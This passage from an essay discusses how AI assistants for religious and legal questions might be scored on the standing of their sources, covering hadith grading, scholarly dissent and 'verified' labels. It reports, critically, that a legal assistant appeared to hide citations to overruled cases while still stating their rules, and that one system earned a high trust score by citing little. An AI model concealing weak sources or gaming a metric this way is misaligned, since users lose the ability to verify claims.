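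A better rule would compare the answer with the overall state of opinion, although developers would still have to decide how much dissent to count. The objection therefore limits how precise a standing score can be, and small differences between two assistants' scores would mean little. An assistant that omits a verdict most critics share would still be at fault.

### Believers and historians

Historians may reject a text that a tradition accepts, or value one that it rejects. Many historians of hadith look for the person through whom all the known chains of transmission pass, and regard that person as the earliest to whom they can securely trace the report. For "Actions are judged by intentions", this is Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died about 130 years after the Prophet. A sceptical historian could conclude that the evidence goes back only to him, while Muslim critics grade the report authentic.

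Historians also disagree with one another. Raja mentions Harald Motzki, who dated reports by comparing both their chains of narrators and their wording. Motzki often reached earlier dates than sceptics such as Schacht had allowed.

Christian texts raise the same difficulty. All the major churches accept the First Letter to Timothy as scripture, but most critical scholars doubt that Paul wrote it. "The New Testament says" is a safe way to introduce a quotation from the letter. "Paul wrote" is contested in a history seminar, although it is normal in a sermon.

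Naming the authority answers this objection fairly well. The statement "Muslim critics grade this report authentic" is true whatever a historian thinks of the critics' methods, and a database can list historians' conclusions beside the critics' grades. Raja likewise borrows the critics' methods for the framework but takes no position on whether their verdicts are true.

The phrase "The Prophet said" is hard to check because it can express either a believer's trust in hadith critics or a historian's conclusion. In an answer about how to pray, a hadith graded authentic is enough to justify the phrase. That grade is not enough for an answer about seventh-century Arabia, where the check should look for historical evidence or an attribution to Muslim tradition. A pass means that the source meets the standard appropriate to the question, but it does not establish that the event happened.

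### Texts that people have reason to discuss

Strict checking can remove sources without removing the claims that came from them. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's assistant was hiding citations to red-flagged cases, which are no longer good law on at least one point. They repeatedly saw it state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. In one answer, the wording came from a Missouri decision that appeared only in the search results below the answer. They called this dangerous because it makes the claims most likely to be false the hardest to verify. A religious assistant with a similar filter might repeat the China saying without citing al-Bayhaqi.

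A model can also score well by leaving out citations. In Li and colleagues' test, a report with no citations that count towards the trust score gets a perfect 1. Farui, a Chinese legal assistant, had the highest average trust score of the seven systems, at 0.91, but scored only 0.03 out of 1 for the amount of legal evidence in its reports. A standing score would need to appear next to citation recall, which gives an unsourced statement zero.

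Models that act as judges can also be too strict. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that several models wrongly rejected valid legal citations when the passage criticised another case or explained why it did not apply. Religious books often contain such passages. Ibn al-Jawzi's collection of forgeries is the right source for the statement that he considered the China saying forged, but a crude check might reject it because the book is full of fabricated reports.

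The standing score gives full credit for disclosure, so people remain free to discuss such texts. Magesh and colleagues concede that an overruled case can still help a lawyer starting to research a question, and many Muslim scholars allow weak hadith for encouragement. The remaining risk is that developers will respond to the score by deleting citations, which is easier than describing them properly.

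### "Verified" labels and machine rulings

Ahmad uses the term "algorithmic religious authority" for the legitimacy people grant to computer systems that produce religious guidance. A green tick marked "verified" could add to that legitimacy. In the abortion example, the positive symbol beside a real case made a wrong answer look reliable. A tick beside a hadith from al-Bukhari would show that the hadith is authentic, but a user could easily take it as approval of whatever ruling the assistant had drawn from the hadith.

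A label such as "Al-Albani: weak" is better than a tick because it shows the user whose judgement it is. It helps less if the user has never heard of al-Albani, and the user still can't see why the developer chose him over another critic.

A search found no statement from a fatwa council on whether assistants should grade their sources. Religious institutions' caution about machine rulings shows in two services that Ahmad describes, neither of which leaves hard questions entirely to a model. Virtual Ifta, a chat service launched by Dubai's religious affairs department, answers a fixed set of common questions. In the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca, Saudi authorities have installed robots that can connect pilgrims to a human scholar by video.

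Ahmad also summarises some of the scholarly debate. In 2024, Shamsuddin discussed when Muslims may use a chatbot, emphasising transparency and the avoidance of authoritative rulings. Latifi argued the same year that language models could undermine the interpretive authority of Shia scholars. Ahmad's own concern is responsibility. In Islamic ethics, a scholar who issues a ruling answers for it to the community and to God. When a chatbot produces one, responsibility is spread across developers, institutions and the people who chose the data, and a user who receives bad guidance may have nobody to appeal to.

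Ahmad recommends that assistants address standing by distinguishing authentic, good and weak hadith, naming the school behind a legal position, and telling users whether they are offering education or a fatwa. He also recommends boards of jurists who can review the systems and correct their mistakes.

Some developers hold a similar view. Haque and Islam, who work at Greentech Apps Foundation, a British maker of Islamic apps, argue that hadith tools need expert supervision and clear records of where their evidence comes from. Sanders refers Magisterium AI users who have doubts to a human.

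A check on standing may itself issue rulings, depending on how far it goes. A librarian could report that al-Albani graded a hadith weak without issuing a fatwa. Deciding that a source is strong enough to tell a particular user "you must" is much closer to a mufti's work. Someone who believes that no machine should issue rulings could accept a program that reports grades but object to one that makes this decision. A cautious developer could have the program report recorded verdicts and send doubtful "you must" statements to a scholar, though this would be slow and expensive for a service that handles hundreds of conversations a day.

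The objection is weaker when developers use the check privately to compare versions of an assistant before release, because no user sees a label. It is strongest when the assistant shows users a mark of approval. It is more honest to name the authority behind the mark, but users who can't judge that authority themselves still depend on the developer's choice.
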